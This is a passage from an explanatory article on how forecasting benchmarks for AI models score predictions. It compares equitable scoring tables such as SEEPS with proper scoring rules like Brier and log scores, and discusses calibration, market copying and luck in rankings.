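The choice of summary, such as the mean or median, should depend on how people will use it. Taggart and Loveday see several advantages in using the mean for rainfall. One is that the expected rain for a week is the sum of the expected rain for each day, while the median for a week generally isn't the sum of the daily medians.

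The other option is to state the scoring rules in the prompt and ask for the answer that earns the most points. This is honest, but the benchmark then also tests whether a system can work out that answer. The results page should say that the answers were chosen to earn points, so that readers don't mistake a tip of 1–0 for the most likely score.

### Tables that give constant answers no credit

Meteorologists have developed tables that pass the simple-strategy test by design. A score is equitable if every constant answer earns the same average when outcomes occur at their usual local rates. One equitable score, SEEPS, is widely used to compare rainfall forecasts, including those of AI weather models. In a place where half of days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain, it gives these penalties:

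| Forecast | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A forecaster who always says "dry" has an average penalty of $\tfrac13(1) + \tfrac16(4)$, or 1. Always saying "light" or always saying "heavy" also gives 1. Missing heavy rain carries the largest penalty because heavy rain is rare.

In August 2026, Taggart and Loveday of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology argued that such tables don't remove the incentive to shift answers. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to a dry day, 50% to light rain and 10% to heavy rain. The table shows her expected penalty for each answer in three different climates. Light rain is twice as common as heavy rain in all three.

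| Share of days that are dry | Say "dry" | Say "light" | Say "heavy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Her belief is the same in all three places, but her best answer is "dry" in the wettest, "light" in the middle one and "heavy" in the driest. In the driest place, heavy rain falls on only one day in 15, so a 10% chance is higher than usual, and her best answer is "heavy" even though she is 90% sure heavy rain won't come.

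The effect can be extreme when forecasts are single numbers. Taggart and Loveday imagine a weather system passing over nine places, each with a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm of rain. Under one equitable score, the best forecast is 11.6 mm in the driest place and 0 mm in the wettest.

Supporters of SEEPS say that it resists hedging, by which they mean relabelling finished forecasts from one category to the next. Relabelling can improve the score only if forecasts of the first category came true less often than that category usually occurs locally. Taggart and Loveday accept this, but point out that it applies to finished records, not to what a forecaster should say beforehand.

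They also used a simulation to test the claim that equitable scores make forecasts as varied as the weather. With three equally common categories, forecasters who reported the category containing their mean chose the middle one more often than it occurred, while those who gave the best answer under an equitable score chose it less often than it occurred. If a benchmark adopted an equitable scoring table to stop AI judges from clustering, the judges might therefore avoid the middle category.

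Equitable tables also need a reliable base rate. Taggart and Loveday could use 34,013 daily rainfall records from Sydney Airport, but there is no comparable set of records for a question about next month's election.

### How current benchmarks ask for probabilities

Several benchmarks avoid these problems by asking for probabilities and grading them with a proper scoring rule. In *FutureEval*, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems submit a probability distribution for each numerical question and a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Metaculus compares models by the difference between their logarithmic scores on the same question. If one model gave 60% to what happened and another gave 40%, the first is ahead by 0.41. A model can't affect its rival's score, so subtracting that score doesn't change which forecast it should submit to maximize its expected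 score. Metaculus combines these differences into a skill score, with GPT-4o set at zero.

ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions, 500 in each round, and has to compare models that never answered the same ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For questions taken from prediction markets, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. For the rest, it uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one part due to the forecaster and another due to the question. New models join the leaderboard only after 50 days, because earlier estimates are too unreliable.

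Subtracting a question's difficulty from a forecaster's score is safe as long as the forecaster's own answers barely affect the difficulty, but dividing by it would reward misreporting. If the market's probability is 80%, its Brier score is 0.04 after a yes and 0.64 after a no, so dividing by that score would make a forecaster's error count 16 times as much after a yes. A forecaster who also believed 80% would then get the best expected score by reporting about 98%.

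*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that breaks each event into yes/no questions and asks for a probability on every one. It averages the Brier scores within each event and then across events. All models get the same news and market prices, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they search. On 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market prices 0.187, a gap well within the margin of error.

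In WC2026-Agents, the World Cup benchmark of Ding and colleagues, each agent gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.471 to 0.483, all worse than the betting market's 0.469. The agents' probabilities correlated closely with the market's, at 0.97 to 0.99 for the first-named team.

Proper scores don't discourage this kind of copying, and a forecaster who trusts the market isn't misreporting by repeating its price. But copying reveals little about a model's own ability. ForecastBench therefore keeps a separate leaderboard for models that receive no market prices.

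### Lists, rankings and ratings

Prophet Arena's method also works for questions with several correct answers, such as which people President Trump would officially meet in 2025. For the earlier question about which of 22 phrases Google would use, a model would give 22 probabilities instead of choosing among about 4.2 million possible sets. The model would no longer benefit from padding its answer, because reporting 50% for a phrase whose chance it estimates at 10% would worsen its expected Brier score on that phrase by 0.16.

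A Brier score averaged over a long list of outcomes can look misleadingly good. In a title race with 30 teams, a forecaster who gives each team an equal chance has an average Brier score of 0.032, although her forecast doesn't favour any team. The organiser should show forecasters' scores next to the score for equal chances or for market prices.

In SoccerArena, forecasters give each team's chance of reaching the semi-finals, and the benchmark checks that the chances add up to four. This check is harmless because exactly four teams get there, so an honest forecaster's probabilities always add up to four. A rule that the tip must match the most likely outcome, however, can reject honest answers.

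For a ranking, the organiser can ask the model for each item's chance of making the top ten. If order matters, the model can give each item's chance of finishing in each place. For ten films, that takes 100 numbers, while giving a probability for every possible order would take about 3.6 million. The ranked probability score can then give credit for placing a film near its actual position.

An AI judge can give a probability for each rating from 1 to 5, and the organiser can score those probabilities against each human's rating separately. If five people give an essay 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the judge scores best by giving 20% to a 3, 40% to a 4 and 40% to a 5. If the organiser instead scored the judge against the average rounded to 4, the judge would score best by putting 100% on 4, which would hide the raters' disagreement.

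### What probabilities cost

Asking for a probability for every possible outcome can be cumbersome, but less often than one might expect. A grid of 36 football scores covers 99.5% of the probability in the match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, and one more cell can hold the rest. Current models also handle simple formats well. Of the 9,316 valid match forecasts in SoccerArena's archive, only 210 needed a second attempt, and the software didn't have to rescale the probabilities in any of them. Longer formats are riskier, as the formatting errors in *WhatIf-Bench* showed.

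A model may follow the format and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Among the 23 models in Prophet Arena, the strong ones typically had calibration errors of 0.05 or less, while weaker ones had errors of 0.06 to 0.2. A benchmark should measure calibration if people will act on the probabilities, though calibration might be a distraction if the only aim is to find which model picks the most winners.

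Luck can look like bad calibration, however. All four agents in WC2026-Agents were underconfident about their top picks, but so was the betting market. The tournament had relatively few upsets, and favourites whose odds implied about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time.

Luck also makes rankings unreliable. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off. Over 100 questions, she still has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probability, and over 400 questions she has a 2% chance. If two forecasters typically differ by 10 points, MacKay would want a gap of 0.02 in their Brier scores over 100 questions before ruling out luck. By the same formula, a gap of 0.005 would take about 1,600 questions.

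MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup contest by 0.002 and concludes that he was probably lucky. He also protected his lead near the end by switching to more cautious probabilities than he believed. To prevent this, he proposes collecting all the forecasts in advance.

Mistakes in the answer key create another small incentive to misreport. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated system that resolved 1% to 5% of questions incorrectly. If 2% of answers are wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain the answer is yes does best by reporting 98%.

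The choice of proper score still affects which skills count. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses has a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but cuts her score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score of about 0.10. Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together.

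### Friendly points beside a proper score

In autumn 2025, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, but few readers know what these numbers mean. Bastani and colleagues explained the gap by comparing the scores with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and 0, the score for perfect foresight. The superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from 0.25 to 0, and the model 60%. This rescaling uses only fixed numbers, so unlike the Brier Index it doesn't change the incentives. For SoccerArena, where assigning equal chances to the three outcomes scores 0.667, the same calculation gives 24% for Gemini and 18% for Mistral.

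SoccerArena uses the Brier score as its main measure and reports the points beside it. This encourages honest reporting of the probabilities but, as explained earlier, not of the tip. A newspaper may also prefer the points table, which ranks a different model first.

The share of exact scores, which SoccerArena already reports, would be a better companion. It is just as easy to understand, and a model does best on it by giving the most likely score, as instructed in the prompt. Gemini and GPT-5.5 tied for first on it, with 15.4% each. An organiser who wants to keep the points could let software choose the tips, as described in the previous section. SoccerArena doesn't collect a probability for every score, but the organiser could estimate these from the expected goals it does collect.
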